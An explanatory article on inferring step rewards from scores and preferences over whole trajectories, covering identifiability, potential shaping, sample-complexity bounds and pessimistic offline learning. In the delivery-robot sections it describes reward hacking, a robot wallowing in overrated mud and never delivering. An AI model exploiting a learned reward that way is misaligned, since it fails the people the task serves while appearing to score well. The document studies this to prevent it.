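# Rewards learned from trajectory labels: are they accurate enough to train strong agents?

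## Learning a reward from labels on whole trajectories

In reinforcement learning, an agent (such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model) learns by trial and error which actions to take. The standard form needs a reward, a number for each step that measures how good it was. For many tasks, nobody can write down a rule for assigning these numbers. Someone who watches a robot cross a yard can usually say whether it did well, and can often say which of two crossings was better, but would struggle to score each turn of its wheels.

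Reward learning from trajectory labels uses these easier judgments of whole trajectories to infer a reward for each step. An agent then trains on the inferred rewards. Training is a severe test of their accuracy, because an agent that searches widely for reward will also find places where the inferred reward is too high.

### States, rewards and returns

At each moment the environment is in some state *s*, such as the robot's position. The agent takes an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one run, or in part of one, so a two-second clip counts. The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it:

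G(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its weight, and at γ = 1 there is no discounting. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

The true reward is the function that expresses what people want from the agent. Experimenters know it in simulations, but in practice nobody does. The learned reward is the function that a program fits to trajectory labels, and the fitted model, often a neural network, is called the reward model.

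A trajectory label is a single judgment, which can be a score for a whole trajectory, a pass or fail, or a preference between two trajectories. *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Geist and colleagues, 2016), for example, uses scores from 1 to 10 that users gave a spoken dialogue system after each appointment-booking conversation. With preferences, the labeller doesn't have to keep a numerical scale consistent from one trajectory to the next. Scores have a different advantage, which the paper points out: they implicitly compare each trajectory with every other scored trajectory, so nobody has to go through the pairs. Because people's time is expensive, many experiments use simulated labels, which a program computes from the true reward.

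### From labels to a policy

The procedure starts with trajectories from any available source, such as random behaviour, a hand-written controller or the logs of an existing system. People or a simulation label them. A program then fits a reward function whose sum along each trajectory predicts the label. Finally, an agent trains on the fitted function with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, as if the environment had supplied the rewards.

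Learning a reward from trajectory labels does not require anyone to perform the task well, whereas classical inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations and usually assumes that the demonstrator acted almost optimally. In *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016) compare the labeller to an Olympic judge, who need not be able to perform the routine.

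The score measures the whole trajectory, so giving it to the agent as a reward at the end of the run, instead of fitting a reward, credits the last state with everything that happened on the way. El Asri and colleagues explain that this goes wrong because similar scores can belong to very different trajectories that finish in the same state, some of them much longer than others.

For scores, the usual fitting loss is squared error. If trajectory τᵢ has score vᵢ, and Ĝ(τᵢ) is the sum of learned rewards along it, the program minimises

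Σᵢ (vᵢ − Ĝ(τᵢ))²

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) uses neural networks to minimise this loss. In the older linear version, the reward of a state is a weighted sum of features, such as the type of ground under the robot. The return is then the same weighted sum applied to the feature totals of the run, so the weights can be found by linear regression of the scores on those totals. The weights then give the reward for each step. Pass or fail labels can be used in the same loss by scoring a pass as 1 and a fail as 0.

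For comparisons, the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one trajectory a logistic function of the difference in returns:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp Ĝ(τ₁) / (exp Ĝ(τ₁) + exp Ĝ(τ₂))

Equal returns give a probability of one half. A lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. The program then minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the actual choices,

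−Σ [y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

where y is 1 if the labeller chose τ₁, 0 if the labeller chose τ₂, and one half for a tie. A choice that agrees with a lead of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, and a choice against it adds 2.13. This is the loss that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied to neural networks and short video clips.

The last stage is training the agent, and the training method affects what can go wrong. A frozen reward stays fixed, with no new labels, while the agent trains on it. In other set-ups, people label some of the new trajectories that the improving agent produces, and the program refits the reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and gathers no new experience.

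### Origins

Early work aimed to learn policies more than rewards. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted a method for swarms of small robots, for which an expert can neither demonstrate the right behaviour nor write a reward for the individual robot. Their robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, a program fits an estimate of the return to the ranking, and a random search guided by that estimate proposes the next policy. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng and colleagues (2011) learned to rank the actions available in a state by trying out continuations from it. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) added a rule for choosing which behaviour to show the expert next. A couple of dozen rankings were then enough to learn a competent policy on two small simulated problems, one of them a model of cancer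 treatment. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) had a simulated expert compare pairs of short runs that began in the same state, and inferred the expert's target policy from the comparisons without learning a reward.

The regression on scores dates from a 2013 paper on dialogue systems by El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin. In 2016 El Asri and colleagues gave the method its current name and proved guarantees for it, and Burchfiel and colleagues analysed the same method on a map rather than in dialogue.

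### A delivery robot

Burchfiel and colleagues made their map by dividing a satellite image into a grid of 45 by 30 squares. The true reward was 10 for road, 1 for grass, 0 for dirt, −5 for shrubs and −10 for trees. To show the arithmetic on a smaller case, suppose a robot delivers parcels across a yard and a person scores three of its runs.

| Run | Road steps | Grass steps | Mud steps | Goal reached | Score |
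|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | yes | 6 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | yes | 8 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | yes | 4 |

There is no discounting. Runs A and B differ by two road steps and two points, so a road step is worth −1. It follows from run B that the goal is worth +10, and from run C that a grass step is worth −3. These values reproduce all three scores exactly. They also give sensible scores for runs that nobody scored. For example, a run with three road steps, one grass step and the goal should score 4.

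No run crossed mud, so any value for mud fits the scores equally well. Burchfiel and colleagues note that linear regression with k features needs at least k independent runs for a unique answer, and this example has four features but only three runs. The value learned for mud therefore depends on something other than the labels. In a neural network, it might depend on a chance resemblance between wet mud and some surface crossed in high-scoring runs.

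Suppose the model happens to give each step in mud +0.5. Fifty steps in mud then earn 25, while a direct delivery over road or grass always earns less than 10. A robot that maximises this reward delays its delivery as long as possible, and never delivers if the run has no end.

This is reward hacking, behaviour that raises the learned reward while failing at the intended task. It is caused by reward misspecification, which means that the reward the agent optimises differs from the true reward in a way that makes the resulting policy worse. The problem may not appear until late in training. At first the robot learns to prefer road to grass, and both rewards rise. Once it discovers the mud, it enters overoptimisation, the stage of training in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

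### Four sources of failure

The data doesn't cover the mud. A delivery robot trained this way could also fail for three other reasons, which need different fixes.

The labels may not express what people want. Suppose the customer would have given run C a 0 because the wheels tore up the lawn, but the labeller watched through a camera that did not show the damage and gave it a 4. The fit then puts grass at −3, while the customer's score implies −5. Random slips tend to average out over many runs, and rounding errors more or less do too. Burchfiel and colleagues observe that a fixed scale adds an error of at most half the distance between neighbouring scores. But if the labeller consistently misses something the customer cares about, the error doesn't average out, and more labels from the same person would only reinforce it.

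The model may also be unable to represent the labeller's judgment. If the state records the robot's position but not whether it carries the parcel, the model receives identical inputs for a loaded run and an empty run over the same two road steps. The labeller gives the loaded run 8 and the empty one −2. Least squares predicts 3 for both, so the robot has no incentive to pick up the parcel. Unlike the error with the mud, this one is at least visible in the fit, because the model misses each score by 5 points. The fix is to add the missing feature or, as Early and colleagues do, to let the reward depend on a memory of earlier steps.

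Situations missing from the data are harder to notice, and giving them a default weight of 0 can still lead to bad behavior. The linear method that Akrour and colleagues introduced in 2011 does this for any sensor state that no run has yet visited. In the yard, a weight of 0 for mud would stop the robot from wallowing. But each step on road loses the robot 1 point, so mud would still be the highest-scoring surface, and the robot would cross any amount of it to avoid a single step of road.

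Burchfiel and colleagues give a condition under which such gaps do no harm. The best policy under the true reward and the best policy under the learned reward must both have expected feature totals that are weighted averages of the totals in the labelled runs. Using the learned reward then loses at most 2(δ + ε) in true return, where δ is the largest error in any score and ε is the largest error of the fit. In the yard both errors are zero, so nothing is lost when the condition holds. However, no average of runs A, B and C contains any mud, so the guarantee doesn't cover the policy that matters. It doesn't cover a delivery with a single road step either.

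Optimisation tends to push an agent away from the states and actions in the labelled data. A common measure of this shift is the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome, and is zero when the distributions agree. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) use it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* to compare the states and actions in the labelled data with those that the trained agent produces.

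Finally, the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward because training stops too soon or exploration never reaches the goal. A poor result is then not evidence against the reward. To tell whether the reward or the training is at fault, Tien and colleagues compare the learned return of the disappointing policy with that of a policy trained on the true reward. If the disappointing policy has the higher learned return, the reward is at fault. This is true of the robot in the mud, which has a learned return of 25, against 8 for run B. A robot that circled on the grass for ten steps, with a learned return of −30, would instead point to a training failure. Weak training can also make a bad reward look good, since an agent that fails to discover the mud will deliver its parcels.

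### What "accurate enough" could mean

In the strictest sense, a learned reward is accurate if its step rewards match the true ones. Most purposes don't require this. If mud is really worth −5 and the model assigns it −20, the error is large, but a robot with a short road to its goal drives around the mud under either value. Because very different reward weights can lead to the same policy, Burchfiel and colleagues call comparing them directly "often uninformative".

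A looser standard is that the learned reward ranks trajectories correctly. Researchers usually test this by held-out accuracy, which is how often the reward predicts labels that were not used to fit it. For comparisons, that is the share of pairs in which the learned reward favours the same trajectory as the labeller. Held-out accuracy is easy to measure, but it covers only the kinds of trajectory that someone collected. The reward with +0.5 for mud orders runs A, B and C correctly.

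A reward of −2 for road, −6 for grass and +100 for the goal also orders every possible pair of deliveries over road and grass correctly, but it produces different behaviour when the goal is far away. Under the original numbers, the penalties for a trip of more than ten road steps exceed the reward for reaching the goal, so the robot does better to stay put. Under the new numbers, it would drive up to fifty road steps.

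The goal of learning a reward is to get a policy that does well under the true reward. Akrour and colleagues wrote in 2012 that an accurate estimate of the return "is but a means" to that end. Burchfiel and colleagues based their measure on the same idea. They find the best policy for the learned reward and divide its true return by that of the best possible policy, so a score of 1 means the two policies do equally well. The measure requires knowing the true reward, so it can only be used in simulations.

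Two theorems by El Asri and colleagues show how step rewards and policies are connected in the linear case. Let ε now stand for the excess error of the fit, meaning how much larger its mean squared error on scores is than the smallest achievable. Then

mean squared error of the step rewards ≤ (λ_M / λ_m) ε

mean squared loss of the policy ≤ [2(C₁ + C₂) / (1 − γ)²] (λ_M / λ_m) ε

Here λ_m is small when the labelled runs contain little information about some combination of features, and λ_M depends on the size of the features in the states included in the average reward error. C₁ and C₂ grow when the best policies for the true and learned rewards spend their time in states that have little weight in that average.

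The bound on the policy is the bound on the rewards multiplied by an extra factor, which can be very large. The term 1/(1 − γ)² is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The robot example shows why a long horizon is dangerous. With γ = 0.9, staying in the mud forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, while two road steps and the goal are worth 6.2, so the robot makes the delivery even though its value for mud is wrong. With γ = 0.99, the mud is worth 50 and the delivery 7.8, so the robot stays in the mud.

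Both theorems assume that the scores equal true returns plus noise that averages to zero, and that the chosen features can express the true reward. The bound on the policy also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the learned reward. These assumptions rule out bad labels, inadequate models and weak agents. Gaps in the data affect the bounds through λ_m. If a feature never occurs in the labelled runs, as with mud, λ_m is zero and neither bound gives any guarantee.

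## What trajectory labels can and cannot determine about the reward

In the delivery example, the value of mud was undetermined because nobody had labelled a run through mud, and more labels would have settled it. But some aspects of a reward stay undetermined however many labels people give, because different rewards can predict exactly the same labels. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) works out how much stays undetermined for several kinds of label, given unlimited labels.

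Each kind of label can be treated as a function that takes a reward function and returns the complete set of labels it would produce, such as the score of every possible run. If two reward functions produce the same labels, no learning program can use those labels to distinguish them, and it may learn either one. This is harmless when every reward function that fits the labels has the same best policies, because a best policy for any of them is then also a best policy for the true reward.

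### Potential shaping

Suppose the delivery robot drives from the depot to a gate and then to the customer's door, and the run's total score is 10. The two steps might be worth 0 and 10, or 4 and 6. No total score can distinguish these, because the only difference is that 4 of the 10 points move to the earlier step.

The two rewards also favour the same policies, as long as every step that arrives at the gate gains 4 and every step that leaves it loses 4. Suppose the robot could also put the parcel in a box beside the gate, and this last step is worth 7 under the first reward and 3 under the second. The door is worth 3 points more than the box under both rewards, and a route that avoids the gate has the same total under both.

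The general form of this change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, with zero for states in which a run ends. The new reward for going from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a* is

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 4 at the gate and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 1. Along a trajectory, the potential of each state in the middle enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. After *n* steps from s₀ to sₙ, what remains is

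G′ = G + γⁿ Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The term with γⁿ vanishes if the run has ended, and also if it goes on forever with γ below 1. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence because it is already in s₀ when it makes its first choice. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best or how the others rank. The ranking of the others matters in practice because training rarely finds the best policy.

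Now suppose that people give an exact score to every possible complete run in the environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that these scores determine the reward except in two respects. First, the reward can still differ by any potential shaping whose potential is zero in every starting state (a nonzero potential there would change the scores). Second, the reward can take any value on unreachable transitions, which are steps that no run from a starting state can include.

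The proof constructs the potential from two rewards that give every run the same total. If their totals differ for the part of a run before some state, their totals for the part after it must differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. This holds however the run continues, so the difference depends only on the state. That difference, adjusted for discounting, is the potential. At the gate, it is 10 − 6 = 4.

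So even perfect scores for whole runs can't guarantee accurate step rewards. Training in the same environment doesn't require accurate step rewards, since an error of 4 points on both steps doesn't make the robot perform any worse.

Here, a state is "unreachable" only if the robot cannot get to it, like a pond behind a locked fence. The learned reward for wading into the pond could be a million without changing any score, or anything the robot does while the fence stays locked. The mud in the yard was reachable, and with unlimited data some labelled run would have crossed it.

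### Noisy comparisons and perfect ones

One might expect preferences to leave much more open than scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model they leave hardly anything more, because the model ties the frequency of each choice to the size of the difference in returns. Skalse and colleagues include a factor β in the model that multiplies the returns, so that a labeller with a high β rarely picks the worse run. With unlimited data the labeller judges each pair again and again. If they choose τ₁ over τ₂ with frequency *p*, then

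G(τ₁) − G(τ₂) = (1/β) log( p / (1 − p) )

At β = 1, for example, a run preferred 88% of the time has a return 2 points higher than the other run's. Comparing every run with one reference run gives all the returns relative to that run's return, which remains unknown. Noisy comparisons of complete runs therefore determine the reward as well as exact scores do, except for a constant added to every return. In terms of shaping, the potential at the start can be any number, provided it is the same in all starting states. The constant doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does a wrong guess about β, because it only rescales the reward.

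Comparisons of fragments (parts of runs) can determine even more. A fragment with no steps has zero return, so comparing it with a single step gives that step's reward. In the gate example, a labeller with β = 1 would prefer the first step to the empty fragment half the time if the step is worth 0, and 98% of the time if it is worth 4. Noisy comparisons of all fragments therefore determine the reward of every transition that can occur in the environment, so shaping the reward would change the comparisons.

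In practice labellers compare two clips, usually of the same length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a constant to the reward of every step then changes no comparison, because both clips gain the same amount. If all runs have the same length, the constant doesn't change which policy is best either. But in a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal. (This isn't potential shaping, which requires a potential of zero where a run ends.) Knox and colleagues met the problem in their own experiments, and suspect that it partly explains why researchers so often force every run to last equally long.

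A labeller who never makes mistakes provides less information than a noisy one, because the frequency *p* is 1 whether the better run leads by a little or a lot. Suppose a run can end in three ways, with returns of 10, 2 and 0. A perfect labeller would give the same ranking if the middle return were 9 instead of 2. A noisy labeller with β = 1 would prefer the best outcome to the middle one 99.97% of the time if the middle return were 2, and 73% of the time if it were 9.

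How precisely a perfect ranking of fragments determines the rewards depends on the environment. Sometimes ties between fragments fix one reward relative to another. For example, if one step of type A always ties with two successive steps of type B, then A must be worth exactly 1 + γ times as much as B. In the most favourable environments, the ranking determines the rewards of all possible transitions up to a common scale factor. In the least favourable, the ranking stays the same under any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zeros at zero. For perfect rankings of complete runs, Skalse and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the remaining ambiguity, and note that some environments leave more.

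| Unlimited labels of this kind | What stays open about the reward | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores of complete runs | Shaping with zero potential at the start; unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states; unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Impossible transitions only | Yes |
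| Perfect comparisons of fragments | Scale and impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order and the zeros | Not always |
| Perfect comparisons of complete runs | Scale, shaping with equal potential in all starting states, unreachable transitions; in some environments, more | Not always |

"Noisy" in this table means that the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Real data sets are also less like the noisy rows than they seem. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that they often have only one label per pair, which doesn't show how often people would prefer one trajectory over the other. The fitted model then learns the strength of a preference indirectly, for example because a single reward function has to fit all the pairs.

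### Why rankings fail under chance

When actions have certain outcomes, a perfect ranking of complete runs is enough for an agent to choose the best one, because it can carry out the top-ranked run. When outcomes are uncertain, the ranking may not be enough. For example, suppose an agent must choose between the middle of three outcomes for certain and an even gamble between the best and the worst. If the best, middle and worst outcomes return 10, 2 and 0, the agent should gamble, because the gamble is worth 5 on average. If they return 10, 9 and 0, it should take the middle outcome. Both sets of returns produce the same ranking, so a program could learn either one. If it learns the wrong one, the agent loses 3 points on average in the first case and 4 in the second.

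Economists call information about order alone ordinal, and information about the sizes of differences cardinal. Choosing between options with uncertain outcomes requires cardinal information. One way to get it without relying on noise is to ask people to compare gambles, which are probability distributions over runs. Preferences between all such gambles determine the returns up to a scale and a constant, neither of which affects the best policy. Skalse and colleagues derive this from the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theorem.

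Cutting runs into clips can cause the same trouble even when nothing is random. Suppose a robot can leave the yard by one step through a hedge, worth −10, or by two steps over gravel. The gravel route is better if each gravel step is worth −4, for a total of −8, but worse if each is worth −6, for a total of −12. A perfect labeller who compares single steps ranks gravel above hedge in both cases, so the labels can't determine which route is better. Knox and colleagues show how to build such an environment for any fixed clip length.

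Language models face a version of the gamble, because the user, not the model, picks the prompt. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers two prompts and two policies, each giving the better answer to a different prompt. Two people may agree on the better answer to each prompt but disagree about the better policy, because they care about different prompts. Their comparisons of answers are identical, so a method that uses only those comparisons must choose the same policy for both and will be wrong for one of them.

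These failures arise only when the range of trajectories to rank is limited. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that perfect rankings of every conceivable endless sequence of states and actions fix all returns up to a scale and a constant, provided γ is at least 0.5. For example, let γ be 0.5, and let each step of an endless run be worth 10, 2 or 0. A run of only 2s has a return of 4, and so does a run that repeats the pattern 0, 0, 10, 10. With the other two rewards set at 10 and 0, a labeller's indifference between these runs shows that the middle reward is 2. If it were 9, the first run would return 18 and the labeller would prefer it.

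"Every conceivable sequence" includes those that the environment rules out, such as one in which a robot jumps straight from the depot to the door. If people rank only the possible runs, the result does not always hold. Skalse and Abate give the example of an environment that branches like a tree, with no further reward at the end of each branch. The returns there can change in any way that preserves their order, as with the outcomes worth 10, 2 and 0.

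### When the environment changes

The guarantees in the table hold only if the agent trains in the environment the labels came from. If someone unlocks the fence, the robot can reach the pond, where the learned reward has never affected a predicted label. That reward comes from the learning program's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some functions over others that also fit the data. If the reward is positive, the robot may stay at the pond, as it did in the mud. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no guarantee is possible if the new environment has very different reachable states.

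Potential shaping is less of a danger. The potentials cancel whatever the transition probabilities are, so the rewards (0, 10) and (4, 6) still favour the same policies if the road becomes slippery. But they can favour different policies if runs start ending in a new place. Suppose the gate jams and any run that reaches it ends there, but the robot can instead hand over its parcel at the depot for 3 points. Driving to the gate is worth 0 under the first reward, so the robot hands over the parcel, but it is worth 4 under the second, so the robot drives to the jammed gate.

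The two rewards can also favour different choices when the discount factor changes. Without discounting, both favour the delivery over an alternative that gives 6 points immediately. At γ = 0.5, the delivery is worth 5 under (0, 10) and 7 under (4, 6), so only the second reward still favours it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the data can't distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping under one discount factor, they can't guarantee a best policy under another, however close, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens next. The theorem covers several standard ways of learning from demonstrations. Scores of complete runs rule out more shaping because they fix the potential at the start of a run, but the gate example shows that they can also fail.

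Sometimes the labels don't determine the discount factor. It affects only the second and later steps of a clip, so comparisons of single steps contain no information about it. Knox and colleagues point out that clips are just one step long in the best-known uses of human preferences to train language models.

Labels from several environments would close some of these gaps. For example, a yard with the fence open would supply runs through the pond. Some evidence for this comes from work on demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared methods that saw demonstrations in a single environment with methods that could choose among several. The methods performed similarly when all the environments gave the same information about the reward, but the single-environment methods increasingly stalled as the environments became more diverse.

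### What the guarantees assume

Unlimited data is a strong assumption even when there are only a handful of outcomes. At β = 1, a labeller picks the worse of two runs about once in 3,000 comparisons if their rewards differ by 8 points, and about once in 8,100 if they differ by 9. Telling these gaps apart using only one pair of runs would take many thousands of labels. With finite data, the same information has to come from many different pairs, and results for finite data need separate guarantees.

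The model of the labeller must also be right. Suppose a labeller presses the wrong button one time in ten, whichever runs are being compared. The labeller then picks the better run 90% of the time for every pair, whether the three outcomes are worth 10, 2 and 0 or 10, 9 and 0. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry model puts the middle outcome exactly halfway between the other two in both cases, and more labels would not correct this error.

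Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available, rather than by return. In the grid world where each step has a reward of −1, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a return of −2, but most people would presumably prefer the first clip. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret determine the set of best policies, even without noise and even if the discount factor is unknown. This helps only if labellers really do judge by regret and can recognise the best actions. Experiments with people would have to test both conditions.

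Some preferences don't fit any reward of this form. Someone might prefer 5 points for certain to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe such caution with a utility function that rises more and more slowly as the return grows. Skalse and Abate show that no reward function's returns match any standard utility function of this kind across all conceivable trajectories.

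Finally, the guarantees require labels for every possible run or every possible pair of runs. No real data set has these, so the reward for some reachable steps stays undetermined, as it did for the mud.

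## How many labelled trajectories a good policy needs

With finitely many labels, a learned reward contains chance errors. Theorists study how quickly the resulting policy improves as labels accumulate in two settings. In the online setting, the agent chooses its own runs and receives a label after each, so it can test whatever it is unsure about. In the offline setting, it has only *n* labelled runs that another policy, called the behaviour policy, recorded earlier.

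The horizon *H* is the number of steps in a run. Unless stated otherwise, each step's true reward is between 0 and 1 and rewards are not discounted, so a run's return is between 0 and *H*.

The usual measure of online learning is regret, the total return lost while learning:

Regret(K) = Σₖ (V* − Vₖ)

Here V* is the best achievable expected return, and Vₖ is the expected return of the policy the agent used in run *k*. If regret grows like √K, the average loss per run shrinks like 1/√K, so a hundred times as many runs reduce it to a tenth.

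Offline results depend on coverage, which compares how often the target policy π and the behaviour policy μ visit the same places. If d(s, a) is the probability of being in state *s* and taking action *a* at a given step, then

C(π) = the largest value of d_π(s, a) / d_μ(s, a) over all steps, states and actions

If the target policy is always on the road at step three and the behaviour policy is there in a quarter of its runs, the ratio for that step is 4. If the target policy enters mud that no recorded run could have entered, the ratio is infinite, and any bound that contains C guarantees nothing.

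### Learning online from one label per run

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied an agent that sees only its total score at the end of each run, plus a record of the states and actions it went through. It estimates the step rewards by the linear regression of the delivery example, with one unknown for every pair of state and action:

r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹ Dᵀv

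Each row of D counts how often one run used each pair, and v lists the scores. The positive number λ keeps the answer unique when the runs leave some pairs undetermined.

The agent then picks the policy with the highest estimated return plus a bonus for combinations of states and actions that its past runs give little information about. This approach, called optimism, would send the delivery robot into the mud to learn the reward for driving through it. When the robot learns online, overrating a surface leads to a few bad runs, whose low scores correct the estimate.

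If the agent knows how its actions change the state, its regret over K runs of H steps is at most of order SAH√K, ignoring logarithms, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 100 states, 4 actions and all constants set to 1, the resulting bound on the average loss per run falls to 10% of the maximum return after 16 million runs. If the agent also saw every step's reward, the best possible regret would be of order H√(SAK), and the same calculation gives 40,000 runs. The true gap may be smaller, because Efroni and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm exists.

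The optimistic agent also has to solve a problem that is computationally hard in general. A version that needs less computation adds random noise to the estimated rewards and plans as if the noisy rewards were the true ones, which raises the bound to (SA)^(3/2) H√K. An agent could instead adjust its policy directly from total scores, without estimating rewards, but the number of runs it needs can then grow exponentially with *H* when good behaviour is hard to find.

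A pass/fail label contains less information than a score. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the chance of a pass is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the run's features, and that the goal is to maximise the number of passes. Under these assumptions, regret still grows only as √K, where K is the number of runs.

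The best policy may now depend on what happened earlier in the run. Suppose the agent can either add 2 to its total for certain or take an even gamble between adding 4 and adding nothing. From a total of −4, the certain option passes 12% of the time and the gamble 26%. From a total of 0, the certain option passes 88% of the time and the gamble 74%. The agent should therefore gamble only when it is behind.

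The bound of Chatterji and colleagues also contains a factor √κ, where κ is large if some runs almost always pass or almost always fail. If the weighted sum can reach 10, κ is about 22,000. Their computationally efficient algorithm needs the extra assumption that the agent can explore every feature, and its regret grows like K^(2/3). Cutting its average regret per run to a tenth therefore takes a thousand times as many runs, compared with a hundred times as many when regret grows like √K.

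A bound that grows with the number of states is not useful when the states are camera images. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm for general function classes whose guarantee depends instead on coverability, the best coverage that any single data distribution could give for all policies at once. They also show that for some problems, learning from outcomes takes exponentially more runs than learning from step rewards. Their algorithm's guarantee is polynomial, so those problems must violate its conditions, for instance by having very large coverability.

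### Why covering single steps can be enough

In offline training, a fitted reward predicts the totals of recorded runs well, but the trained policy will produce different runs. The obvious way to bound the error on those runs is to use the ratio between how often the trained policy and the behaviour policy produce the same whole run, but this ratio can be enormous. For example, a behaviour policy that chooses between two actions at random for 20 steps takes each action half the time, so C is at most 2, but it produces any particular sequence of actions only once in 1,048,576 runs on average.

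Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the small ratio is the one that matters. If J(π) is the true expected return of a policy, Ĵ(π) is its expected return under the fitted reward, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) √( C(π) log(M/δ) / n )

where M is the number of reward functions that the fit could choose from, one of which must be the true reward.

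Errors in the learned reward could cancel in the recorded runs but not in new ones. Suppose the recorded runs reach a gate by several routes and leave it by several others. By the same reasoning as for potential shaping, a reward that fits well must have nearly the same error on every route to the gate and the opposite error on every route from it. The errors therefore still cancel when a new policy combines these routes differently. This argument fails at states that are rare in the data, but C limits how often the new policy visits them.

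For a language model that writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the state is the whole text so far. Texts that begin differently can therefore never reach the same state, so covering single steps is as demanding as covering whole trajectories.

Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels are statistically no harder to learn from than step labels, up to polynomial factors in the horizon *H*, and that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. Those factors can still be large, since at a horizon of 100, one extra factor of *H* means a hundred times as many labelled runs.

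If the agent can restart from intermediate states, it can also turn outcomes into step rewards by trying out continuations. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage of any reference policy, used as the reward, preserves the best policy, while expected returns can fail to. The advantage is the return expected after an action minus what the reference policy would have earned from the same state. Suppose a robot can deliver now for 6 points or wait one step and deliver for 5. If rewards are expected returns, delivering now earns 6, but waiting earns 5 for the decision to wait and another 5 for the delivery, so the agent waits. If rewards are advantages and the reference policy delivers at once, delivering now scores 0 and waiting scores −1.

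### Pessimism

The bound for a fitted reward holds only for policies that the labelled data covers well, and training may choose a policy that it covers poorly. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 that a policy trained on a reward fitted to Bradley–Terry comparisons can fail for this reason, but that a pessimistic version of the same fit succeeds under suitable coverage.

Suppose labellers compare road with grass 10,000 times and mud with road once. Mud is 1 point worse than road, so a labeller with β = 1 prefers mud 27% of the time. If the labeller prefers mud in that single comparison, the fit gives mud the highest reward the model allows, and the robot heads for it. Another million comparisons of road with grass would not help. A pessimistic learner gives each surface the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. With only one comparison, that reward is very low for mud, so the robot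 takes the road.

Pessimism is the opposite of the optimism used in online learning. An offline agent needs it because, if it overrates mud, it never gets the score that would correct the mistake. Pessimism also differs from giving unseen states a default reward of 0, which was the highest value of any surface in the yard.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, build pessimism into an algorithm called OPAC. It keeps a current policy (the actor) and repeatedly fits two functions together: a reward for each step, and a critic that estimates the return from each step to the end of the run. Both come from whichever pair minimises

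lead over the data + w × Bellman error + w × squared error on the scores

The lead over the data is how much better the critic rates the current policy's actions than the recorded ones. The Bellman error measures how far the critic's value at one step is from that step's reward plus its expected value at the next. The weight w sets how strongly the data constrain the fit. Minimising the lead selects the critic that rates the current policy lowest, relative to the recorded actions, while still fitting the scores. If no recorded run entered the mud, the critic can assign a low value to entering it without fitting the scores any worse, so a policy that enters it gets a low rating.

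OPAC then reweights each action's probability by an exponential of the critic's value for that action, and repeats. After K rounds it returns a random mixture of the K policies, so each run picks one of them at random and follows it to the end.

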